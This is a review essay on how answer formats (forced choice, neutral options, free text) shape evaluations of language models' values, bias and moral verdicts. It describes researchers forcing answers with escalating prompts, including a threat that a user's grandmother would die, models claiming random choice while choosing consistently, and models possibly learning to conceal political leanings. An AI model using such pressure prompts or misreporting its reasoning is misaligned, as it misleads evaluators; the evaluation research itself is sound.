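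OpenAI describes these refusals as safety-based, which leaves out most reasons for not giving a verdict. In *Instruct refusal when using Model response format*, a post on the company's forum, a developer asked OpenAI to let a model refuse when an image contained nothing to extract. A model that lacks the facts to judge a moral case, or thinks that neither answer is right, is in the same position. The request isn't unsafe, so the developer can't count on the model to object through the refusal channel.

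Other rules make it harder for a model to signal a problem inside the schema. When OpenAI introduced the feature, the programmer Simon Willison noted that developers had to make every listed field required and forbid all others. Under those rules, a model can't leave out the verdict or add a field to say what is wrong with the question.

If a system applies only a mask and has no separate channel for refusals, the model can't refuse in the usual way, even for safety reasons. The software blocks the first word of "I can't help with that" because no valid output starts that way. If the schema has a free-text field, the model may put its refusal there, and a program that doesn't check for refusals will record it as an answer. If the only field is a verdict with two values, the model has to return one of them instead of refusing, and people reading the data won't know that it would have refused.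 Schemas can affect how safely a model behaves, so developers should run their safety tests with the schema in place.

Adding a value such as "cannot judge", with a description of when to use it, may not solve the problem, because a model may still not use it when it should. Verma tested something similar by giving models requests that none of the available software functions could handle. Qwen3-8B correctly called none of them 91.5% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 79%, and Mistral-7B only 46%, even though Mistral was about as good as Llama at making the right call when a suitable function was available.

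## Neutral and abstaining options in tests of model values

Like a verdict field with two permitted words, a forced-choice test of a model's values makes the model take a side. The obvious fix is to add an option that takes no side, and researchers have offered models "equal", "it depends", "cannot say" and "none of these". Tests often merge these answers, although they mean different things.

If a test asks whether honesty or privacy should come first when the two conflict, it could include a second question to check what each neutral answer meant.

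| Answer | What it means here | A follow-up that would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | The two values have the same weight. | Make the breach of privacy slightly worse. Privacy should now win. |
| It depends | Honesty wins in some cases and privacy in others. | Describe particular cases. The answers should become definite and differ between cases. |
| Cannot say | The question gives too little information, or the model has no view. | Supply more information. If the answer stays the same, there may be no view. |
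| None of these | Something else, such as safety, should come before both. | Add safety to the options. The model should choose it. |

### Stated and revealed priorities

The 24 models tested in *Mind the Gap* chose a neutral option in about half to all of their answers to direct questions about values. One of the two neutral options combined "it depends" with "cannot decide", so choosing it could mean either a conditional view or no view. In a second part of the study, which used detailed dilemmas, the other neutral option, "Equal", meant that both actions were "equally valid/invalid", so the answer didn't show whether a model approved of both or rejected both.

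The researchers tested whether the values a model puts first in the abstract also guide its choices in particular cases. They call the abstract answers *stated* preferences and the choices in particular cases *revealed* preferences, though both are answers to written questions. For stated preferences, they paired 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity, and asked about each pair in five wordings. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas, including one about an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each dilemma offered two actions, and a language model had already labelled the values behind each. When the tested model chose an action, they counted a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind the other action.

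Each part produced a ranking of the 16 values. The researchers compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where *d* is the distance between a value's places in the two rankings and *n* is 16. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

When both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice, the correlation between the two resulting value rankings varied widely across models. Adding neutral options to only the abstract questions raised it markedly. For example, Llama 3.1 405B's correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, so the typical distance between a value's positions in the two rankings fell from 5.8 places to 3.6. When the dilemmas also had neutral options, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models.

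The improvement suggests that models used the neutral options mainly where their preferences were weak, since discarding answers at random would normally make a ranking noisier and the match worse. More capable models also showed a closer match in this set-up, but not in the other two. Part of the gain may have come from the wording, because the forced-choice baseline reproduced an earlier test whose questions varied more.

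The later collapse is harder to interpret because the rankings exclude neutral answers, which the researchers said would create too many ties to rank the values. Suppose a model takes a side in only five questions about privacy and picks privacy every time, but takes a side in 100 questions about truthfulness and picks truthfulness in 80. Privacy ranks higher, with a win rate of 100%, although the model picked it only five times. A low correlation between rankings like these doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values, since there may be too few choices left to rank the values. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter models, for example, were neutral in nearly all the dilemmas. The researchers left out of the comparison any model that was neutral more than 99% of the time.

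*Mind the Gap* recommends that future tests represent neutrality instead of discarding it. Researchers could count "equal" as half a win for each value, but they would need to count "it depends" separately. Scoring both answers the same way would repeat the error of reward models that treat every tie as equality.

The exclusion may also explain a failed experiment in the same study. The researchers put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and told it always to follow the higher-ranked value. This rarely brought the models' choices in the dilemmas closer to their rankings, and it consistently moved Claude models' choices further away. The prompt imposed a strict order on models that had often declined to rank the values.

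### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known forced-choice test of model values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and told them to answer with only "A" or "B". They asked about pairs in both orders and used how often a model chose each outcome to estimate the probability that it prefers one to the other.

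To turn these probabilities into a scale, they used a Thurstonian model, an older relative of the Bradley–Terry model. It treats the value of each outcome, its *utility*, as varying around an average μ with variance σ², so that

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

The function Φ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. If a model splits its choices evenly between two outcomes, they get the same average utility. This is correct for an indifferent model. But a model that always picks option A also splits its choices evenly once the researchers swap the order, and a model whose answer depends on details the question leaves out may do the same.

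Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models produced more coherent scales. For the largest models, under 1% of the sampled triples contained a preference cycle. Larger models also chose more decisively and consistently, which the researchers took as a sign of *completeness*, meaning a preference or a settled indifference between any two outcomes. A forced choice is a weak test of completeness, because a model that can't compare two outcomes still has to pick one. Some evidence suggests that the scales reflect more than the response format. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

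To compare lives, the team used outcomes that varied in both the country and the number of people, *N*, and fitted a curve for each country *X*:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

On this curve, each doubling of the number of lives adds the same amount of utility. The exchange rate between two countries comes from finding the numbers of lives that have equal utility. If both countries have the same slope, *a*, then *N* lives in country *X* are worth *M* lives in country *Y* when

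$$\frac{M}{N} = e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a}.$$

With a slope of 1 and a gap of 2.3 between the intercepts, one life in *X* is worth about 10 in *Y*. If the slope is 0.5, the same gap makes it worth about 100. A modest preference between countries can therefore produce a very large exchange rate if the number of people involved has little effect on the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues reported that, for GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly 10 in the United States.

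Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this result came from the lack of a neutral option. They asked GPT-4o to compare every pair of the same 11 countries, in both directions. A four-point scale without a midpoint produced an uneven ranking, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale with a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose the midpoint in every comparison, so all 11 countries got the same score. Khan and colleagues concluded that such outputs are largely constructed in response to how researchers ask.

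Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated this in the original paper. They wrote that GPT-4o might deny preferring one country's people if asked outright, and that only its overall pattern of choices revealed the preference. Both teams therefore expect a model to say it values people equally and still lean one way under pressure, but they disagree about which answer shows its values.

I doubt the lean is random, since two different forced formats produced it. The neutral answers could reflect equal concern for everyone or a trained response to a sensitive question. Khan and colleagues calculated an average score for each country, not an exchange rate, so their result doesn't show how GPT-4o would trade ten lives in one country against one in another. The forced choice is the more relevant test for a system that has to allocate the last hospital bed, but whether the model gives a neutral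 answer matters more if the system can refer the decision to a person.

A ranking that disappears completely is also an extreme case. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues had five models choose between versions of a job applicant's cover letter, for instance an individualist one and a collectivist one. They used four-, five- and six-point scales, of which only the five-point scale has a midpoint. The average ratings differed little across the three scales, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.09 on a range from 0 to 1, depending on the cultural trait.

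In a later online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika said that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. The large ratios may therefore occur mainly in quick, one-letter answers. Arctotherium later used a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. Repeating a forced choice can show whether the ratios persist, but testing whether they depend on the lack of a neutral option requires adding one.

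### Moral rankings that change with the order

If a model's forced choices come from a ranking of moral values, they should be *transitive*. A model that judges disloyalty worse than unfairness, and unfairness worse than disrespect, should also judge disloyalty worse than disrespect. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Do large language models rank moral values?*

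Each question described two situations and asked which was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being, which gives 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used six groups of situations, from the most to the least severe, and presented every pair in both orders, producing 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets in all. For each question, they read the model's probabilities of answering "1" and "2" directly, rather than sampling answers repeatedly.

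They compared each set with three standards. The loosest requires a single ranking that the model follows with a probability of at least 50% on every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. Only 8 met the version that requires 90%. The third standard allows a model to switch between several rankings, as long as each is transitive, and 13 sets met it. For any three principles *x*, *y* and *z*, it requires that

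$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \le 1,$$

where *P* with two subscripts is the probability of judging the first principle's violation worse than the second's. If a model always judges *x* worse than *y* and *y* worse than *z*, it can't be evenly split between *x* and *z*, because the left side would be 1.5. With seven principles there are further conditions of this kind.

Thirty-six of the 60 sets formed a ranking, whereas only about 1 in 416 would have if a coin toss had decided which way each pair leaned. But reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one group of situations, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second-least serious in the other. A habit of choosing whichever situation comes first can even produce what looks like a ranking, if the questions consistently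 list some principles before others.

Averaging hid these problems. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to share almost the same moral ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the 12 sets it was averaged from. *Utility Engineering* also averages over the order of the options, so its coherent scales could hide some similar instability. The comparison is imperfect because Wasson and colleagues also averaged over different situations, and a model might have good reason to rank principles differently from one situation to another.

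The models had no neutral option, so the test can't show how much of the instability came from near ties. The situations in each group were fairly similar in severity, and a model that found two of them equally bad would still have had to choose between them. Gemini occasionally gave words such as "Both" or "Neither" some probability, but always less than 0.1%, which is unsurprising because the prompt asked for only a number. The researchers also switched off reasoning in all five models. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the loosest standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% standard in 6.

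### Preferences that survive a neutral option

In some tests, adding a neutral option leaves the underlying pattern of answers largely unchanged. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, studied social bias by having ten open-weight models choose between two groups or two stereotyped statements, with no information that would justify either choice. They then added a third option, "Prefer not to answer".

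They measured bias as the gap between the shares of choices going to each side, so 0 means an even split and 100 means one side is always chosen. When the third option was available, they calculated the gap only from answers that took a side. The table gives the gender results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column is this gap multiplied by the share of answers that took a side, which gives a rough figure for all answers together.

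| Test | Gap when forced | Neutral answers | Gap among the rest | Rough gap over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped sentences (StereoSet) | 61.0 | 2.2% | 60.8 | 59 |
| Stereotyped sentences (RedditBias) | 74.6 | 19.9% | 80.4 | 64 |
| Questions without enough evidence (BBQ) | 26.0 | 92.6% | 14.4 | 1 |
| Who should get a benefit, such as a job (DiscrimEvalGen) | 77.4 | 91.9% | 32.6 | 3 |
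| Who is likelier to have made a toxic remark (DecodingTrust) | 95.2 | 24.4% | 96.6 | 73 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option rarely moves the gap by more than 5 points, but in their results for gender, the gap moved by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test. Fifteen of those were on BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, where most models gave neutral answers most of the time. On StereoSet, the gap moved that far for only one model.

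The two ways of counting measure different things. If Llama doesn't choose between job applicants 92% of the time, it gives far fewer biased recommendations than if it always had to choose, but it still favours women when it does choose. Marcuzzi and colleagues are right to warn that a high rate of neutral answers doesn't show that a model has no bias. But the gap among the remaining answers can also mislead, because it may describe only a tiny share of the model's answers. For example, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama model was neutral in 99.5% of its answers on BBQ, so a gap among the rest would describe only 0.5% of them.

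The study also casts doubt on models' claims to have no basis for a choice. When forced to answer, some models said they were choosing at random, yet they often picked the same group after the researchers swapped the options. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 70B to answer randomly, the gap on DiscrimEvalGen was still about 72 points. Other models followed the instruction better, with OSS-120B's gap on StereoSet falling from 65 points to under 3.

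Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that models' preferences between sources of information persisted in a similar way. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person. They first presented the tables without sources, then attributed them to different ones, such as a government agency and a social media user, and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. When the models had to choose an answer, they generally favoured governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

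When "Can't be answered" was added as a third answer, 11 of the 13 models ranked the sources in the same order as before. This is good evidence that the forced choice hadn't created the ranking. However, most of the models hardly used the new option. OLMo-2 7B gave it an average probability of 0.2%, and only four of the 13 gave it more than 25% when the tables had no sources, even though nothing in the question could then settle the conflict. The result also covers only the order of the sources, not how strongly the models preferred one to another. And a preference about whom to believe may be more likely to persist when a neutral option is available than a preference about whose life to save, because developers have more reason to train models to be even-handed about the latter.

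### Personality tests and the case for a forced choice

Researchers have a reason to exclude neutral or agreeable answers, because these can sound best. Personality questionnaires usually have people rate their agreement with statements about themselves on a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Someone who wants to look good can agree with every flattering statement. Forced-choice tests prevent this by making people choose between statements, ideally ones that sound equally good.

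*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave both kinds of test to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The forced-choice test separated the models' personalities more clearly, and its results depended less on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. These are useful properties in a test, but they don't prove that the forced-choice scores were more accurate, because a format that forbids agreeing with everything will tend to spread the models out whatever their personalities. The format also measures traits against each other, so a model that is both very conscientious and very agreeable has to choose which trait to show.

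The same trade-off applies to values. If a model calls every pair of values equal because that answer is safe, a forced choice may reveal a preference that the neutral option hides, but it may also create one. Testing the model both with and without the neutral option, as Khan and colleagues did, at least shows how much its answers depend on the format.

### Neutral options that models underuse or overuse

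Models may also fail to take a neutral option when they should. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected questions on which people disagree, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste. In early trials, GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt didn't mention neutrality, and was more likely to stay neutral when the prompt listed it as an option. Five models were then fairly neutral when they answered the questions directly, but much less so when they judged two short arguments for opposite sides, even though they could declare a tie. Choosing the better argument doesn't necessarily mean taking a side on the question, and the researchers found that the quality of reasoning and presentation influenced the verdicts.

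Researchers can more easily tell whether a neutral answer is appropriate when the problem has a known solution. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) uses problems such as matching two groups of people according to their preferences. A matching is stable if no two people would both rather be with each other than with their current partners. When people can rank partners equally, stricter kinds of stability are sometimes impossible. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a short list of possible matchings and asked for one that met a particular standard.

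Some lists ended with "none of the above". No model chose that option when a correct matching was on the list, but all four chose it too rarely when no correct matching was listed. Nearly all the wrong answers were matchings that met a weaker version of the standard. This is displacement, even though the right answer, "none of the above", was available. In a test of values, a model could similarly choose a moderately acceptable action instead of saying that neither action is right.

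When the models had to construct a matching themselves, permission to report that no solution existed helped them recognise impossible problems but also led them to give up on solvable ones. In simpler questions about whether one item ranked above another, adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro notice when information was missing, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it even when the answer followed from the question.

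Training can make models overuse an abstaining option far more. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, retrained a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on data that included examples of declining to answer when a question gave no basis for choosing between two people. Rath then added "Cannot be determined" as an option to school science questions, all of which had correct answers. The original model chose it 14% of the time. Four versions retrained with different amounts of these examples chose it between 63% and 95% of the time. The most affected version answered 75% of the questions correctly without the extra option and 4% with it. It could still answer the questions, but it had learned to take the option whenever one appeared.

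Some small models do this without any retraining. The 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 chose "Cannot be determined" on 93% of questions in a harder science test. Large models are much less likely to fail so badly, but Rath's result suggests a check that researchers could add to tests of values. If a model always answers "no preference" between one life in Japan and one in the United States, a researcher could also ask it to choose between saving one person and saving a thousand in the same country. If it still answers "no preference", its first answer is weak evidence of how it values the two nationalities.

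## Fixed verdicts compared with free-text answers

A neutral option gives a model one more possible answer, but whoever writes the test still chooses the options. Researchers can instead remove the list and let the model answer in its own words. As with open survey questions, someone then has to sort the answers into categories before anyone can count them.

### The Political Compass Test

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of this kind, using models that are now mainly of historical interest. The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. Their answers place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian.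 Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier articles in which researchers had given the test to language models. In ten of them, the researchers used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

The team first showed ten models the four options without requiring them to choose one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions never did, and even the most compliant model didn't choose one for about a quarter of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the answers the test would count as invalid. Of these, 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides, but only six were refusals.

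The researchers then used increasingly forceful prompts to make the models choose an answer. The mildest prompt asked for only the label, and the harshest claimed that the user's grandmother would die. Both GPT-3.5 versions gave a valid answer at least 80% of the time, while the GPT-4 versions hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt contained threats. GPT-3.5 also gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements when the researchers made small wording changes, such as swapping "your view" and "your thoughts".

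Finally, the team removed the options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write, for example, a blog post about each statement, still instructing them to take a clear stance for or against. GPT-4 sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and its labels matched the researchers' reading in 199 of 200 cases. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements when it chose from the list but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23 statements, and neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

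Röttger and colleagues report that the free-text answers were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian. The one-way pattern suggests a simpler explanation, that a model may tend to agree when it picks from a list or to argue against a statement when it writes an essay. Either tendency would make it agree less in free text, so it would look more right-wing when responding to left-wing statements and more libertarian when responding to authoritarian ones. Researchers could check this by pairing each statement with its opposite.

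Free text didn't make the answers fully stable either. GPT-3.5's answers still agreed with 13 statements in some cases and disagreed with them in others, depending on the format the prompt asked for, such as a blog post or a podcast. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to test models in the situations they care about and to limit their claims to those situations.

### Blame in everyday dilemmas

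Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) made a larger and more recent comparison in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum has five labels: the narrator is at fault, the other party is at fault, everyone is at fault, no one is at fault, or the post gives too little information.

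In one post, a man tried to nudge his girlfriend away from a cup of Earl Grey because caffeine makes her very anxious, and she felt judged. Three of the four models tested answered that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced the man's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four answered that he was at fault.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared four prompt formats on 1,200 texts (100 original posts and 1,100 altered versions of posts). The standard prompt asked for a label and then a one-paragraph explanation. A second prompt reversed that order, and a third moved the instructions into the system prompt. The fourth, which they call unstructured, contained only the post, and another model later sorted the replies into the five categories. The table shows how often each format's verdict differed from the standard prompt's on the 100 original posts.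 For comparison, the first column shows how often three runs of the standard prompt did not all agree, across the whole collection.

| Model | Standard prompt repeated | Explanation first | Instructions in system prompt | Post only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |

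Removing the instructions made by far the biggest difference. The models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases with the standard prompt and 9.2% with the post only. With the post only, 21.0% of replies gave no verdict, compared with 0.2% when the prompt required an explanation followed by a label. The replies tended to offer sympathy and practical advice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that these models act as moral judges because of how they are prompted, not by default.

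The researchers chose a sample in which GPT-4.1's original verdicts were split equally among the four kinds of blame, so the 38.2% does not show how often the models would blame people who post on the forum. In the full collection, more than half of the models' verdicts blamed the other party.

The balancing also weakens the claim that the format matters more than any other factor in the study. Altering the story flipped 12.4% of verdicts, but the researchers measured this on the full collection, where the most common verdict was also the most stable. Only 8.9% of verdicts against the other party flipped, compared with around half of those blaming everyone or no one. The balanced sample contained many more of these unstable verdicts, so any change would probably have flipped more verdicts there. The same problem affects the table's first column.

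### What the bare post leaves out

The unstructured prompt removed both the labels and the request to judge, so their effects can't be separated in this study. Most posts still asked whether the narrator was in the wrong, but the question now came from the narrator. With the standard prompt, the model was "a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas" and had to assess someone else's post, whereas with the post alone it was replying to the person who wrote it. People tend to be gentler when talking to a friend than when talking about one. If models do the same, the recorded blame would fall even if the labels had no effect.

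Two more prompts would help separate these effects. One could ask who was at fault and let the model answer in its own words, and the other could ask for a reply to the narrator followed by a label. The Political Compass study used a prompt close to the first. It removed the options but still required the model to take a stance, and answers still changed on about a third of the statements. But it also replaced a direct question with a writing task, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the options.

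In the structured formats, the models could avoid a verdict by choosing "more information needed", but they rarely did. That label was only for posts with missing details, so a model that had all the facts and preferred not to judge had no suitable option. When sorting the free-text replies, the researchers used the same category for any reply that gave advice without a moral judgement. The rise from 0.2% to 21.0% is therefore partly due to this broader definition.

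The sorting also introduced errors. Two people who classified a sample of the free-text replies agreed on 66.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.57. GPT-4.1-mini, which sorted the full set, agreed with each person on only about half of the replies checked. It put 40% of those replies under "no verdict", while the two people put 15% and 19% there. If it overcounted by the same ratio in the full set, the true share of "no verdict" replies would be about 8% to 10% instead of 21.0%. That correction may be too strong, because the researchers deliberately included many ambiguous replies in the check. Sorting errors also inflate the last column of the table, because a misfiled reply can look like a changed verdict.

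The evidence that blame fell is stronger. When the two people only had to judge whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, alone or with others, their kappa rose to 0.76, and the sorting model's labels closely matched both of theirs. In replies to bare posts, 775 cleared a narrator whom the model had blamed in its standard verdict, while only 100 blamed a narrator it had cleared.

### Verdict first or explanation first

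The order of the verdict and the explanation could matter because each token a model writes depends on the ones before it. An explanation written first can influence the verdict, whereas one written afterward can justify the verdict but can't change it.

Asking for the explanation first raised the share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one from 15.2% to 20.5% and lowered the share that blamed only one side from 71.0% to 67.2%. The exact size of the shift is uncertain because the published shares for the explanation-first format add up to only about 88%, even including cases that gave no verdict. The shift may occur because a model that has just described how both people behaved is less likely to blame only one of them.

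The number of changed verdicts is weaker evidence that order matters. Moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, almost as many as the 22.8% changed by putting the explanation first. It also shifted them the other way, with 78.8% now blaming only one side. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical, but in their published prompts the system-prompt version also has shorter label definitions, so its effect may come partly from the wording.

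Reasoning models work through a problem before they write either a verdict or an explanation, so they should be less sensitive to the format if thinking first makes verdicts stable. The researchers tested four early reasoning models on the three structured formats, but not on the bare posts. The table shows the share of texts on which each model reached the same verdict in all three formats.

| Developer | Reasoning model | Standard model |
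|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, 69.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 67.8% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 61.3% | V3, 58.6% |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B, 64.0% | Qwen2.5 72B, 59.6% |
| OpenAI | o3-mini, 78.4% | GPT-4.1, 58.9% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparisons because each pair shares a base model. Reasoning barely helped in either. OpenAI's two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the large gap between them.

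When models rechecked their conclusions in all three formats, their verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they rechecked in none. Different models tended to recheck on the same posts, which suggests that those dilemmas were harder, so rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement.

### How much answers really differ between formats

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) describe the larger models they tested as relatively consistent, both between multiple-choice and open-ended answers and between different wordings of a question. They used GPT-4 to help write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, and Llama 3 to sort the open-ended answers by whether they supported or opposed the topic. Models were less consistent on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones,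 such as Thanksgiving.

Moore and colleagues' results conflict less with the Political Compass results than they seem to. On Moore and colleagues' measure, identical answers score 0 and a complete switch from support to opposition scores about 0.46. In the Political Compass study, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of 62 statements. If all 19 were complete switches and every other answer matched, its average score would be about 0.14. People in Moore and colleagues' study averaged 0.29 across related questions on the same topic. A model can therefore reverse its position on nearly a third of questions and still look more consistent than people. The comparison is rough, because related questions can reasonably have different answers and Moore and colleagues didn't test people in both formats.

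The more detailed figures in that study measure how consistent each model was within a format when it answered several questions on the same topic. Most models were somewhat more consistent with multiple choice, though Llama 2 was more consistent in free text. These figures don't measure agreement between formats, since a model could be perfectly consistent within each and still take opposite sides in the two.

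Liu et al. (2025) tested models with ConflictScope, a program that generates situations in which two values conflict. In open-ended settings, the models moved away from protective values, such as harmlessness, and towards personal ones, such as the user's autonomy. This shift favours the person the model is answering, as did the more lenient replies to the Reddit posts. Some of it may therefore come from having a user to answer rather than from the lack of fixed options.

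*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a more extreme result from a benchmark called STONIC, which compared the values that models ranked highly in a questionnaire with the values they expressed in free-text responses to situations. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.04. But the questionnaire covered general values and the situations called for action, so the two differed in content as well as format, and a person's answers to them might not match closely either.

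Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on scenarios with two reasonable courses of action. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. That consistency is useful for anyone who only wants to know which of two models is more traditional. But every version of the test kept the two options, so the results don't show whether the order would hold for free-text answers. Didenko and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether forced choices make models' cultural leanings look weaker or stronger.

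### Sorting free text into options

Free-text answers can combine several options, and sorting each answer under only one option loses the rest. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese, each with four possible courses of action. The tested models didn't see these options. Two other models judged each reply and matched it to every option it fitted. In a dilemma about a flooded road, the tested model advised taking a detour and calling for help, but also stopping somewhere safe to cool down. This reply fitted two of the options, and a judge limited to one would have recorded only the detour.

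The two judges also disagreed on how to rank the eight tested models when each reply could match only one option, but they agreed when replies could match several. This comparison may overstate the advantage of allowing several matches, because the researchers had chosen these two judges from five candidates partly for giving consistent rankings.

A small share of replies, from 0.47% for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.54% for Doubao Seed 1.6, fitted none of the four options. Hao and colleagues read 100 of these replies. In 62 of them, the model took the problem to the police, the courts or another institution, and the other 38 stated moral principles without saying what to do. The researchers call these cases errors. Some of the 62 might be better called sensible answers that the option writers hadn't thought of.

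Matching a reply to several options records more of it, but the scoring can then penalise the additional match. Each option comes with about 13 points that a good argument for it might cover, and the reply's score for that option, *S*, is the percentage it covers. The final score is a weighted average over the matched options:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1.5\,S_{\text{best}} + \sum S_{\text{other}}}{1.5 + n}.$$

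Here "best" is the option annotators considered closest to universal values, and *n* is the number of other matched options. Suppose a reply covers 8 of 13 points for the best option, which gives a score of 61.5. If the judge also matches the reply to a second option and finds 5 of that option's 13 points, the score falls to 52.3, although the reply hasn't changed.

The prompt also partly constrained the free-text replies by telling models to discuss consequences, justification, risk, responsibility and feasibility, and the judges scored the replies under the same five headings. A high score therefore shows that a model covered the expected arguments, but not which values guided its choice.

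A judge can also give scores instead of labels. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), a judge model rates each free-text answer to a value conflict on two dimensions. Scoring avoids putting each answer into a single category, but it brings back the difficulties of rating scales.

Researchers can check a sorting method more directly when they know the correct answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models predict how particular people had answered surveys in the US and Germany. They compared eight ways of getting an answer, using 32 million simulated responses. One method restricted the model's output to the survey's options, while another let the model write freely and then had it sort its own text into those options.

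For votes in three elections, restricting the choice worked slightly better than free text. It improved on a common baseline method by 0.02 to 0.03 points more, on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. For seven questions about social and cultural change, free text did better by a similar margin. A ballot is already a closed list, so a longer answer adds little, whereas an attitude may be harder to fit into five options. This explanation is tentative because there was only one set of attitude questions. The study measured how well models imitate other people, so it doesn't show which format better reveals a model's own leanings.

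### Developers' political-bias tests

By late 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models' political bias with free text. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises tests such as the Political Compass for relying on multiple-choice questions, which cover only a small part of what people ask. OpenAI's own test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one, with a neutral question in the middle.

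A version of GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that;
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier ones. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users show any sign of political bias, partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

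These categories reverse the rule of the Political Compass, which did not accept neutral answers. In OpenAI's test, a model that presents a political opinion as its own gets a worse score, however well it argues. That is a reasonable policy for a product with users of every political persuasion, but the score can't show which opinions a model would express if it were free to. A good score could come from a model with no political leaning or from one that has learned not to express one.

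Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) describes Anthropic's test, which uses pairs of prompts that approach a topic from opposing political sides. One pair, given in eWeek's *Anthropic*, asks a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and then that the act weakens it. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused. Fortune (2025) reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

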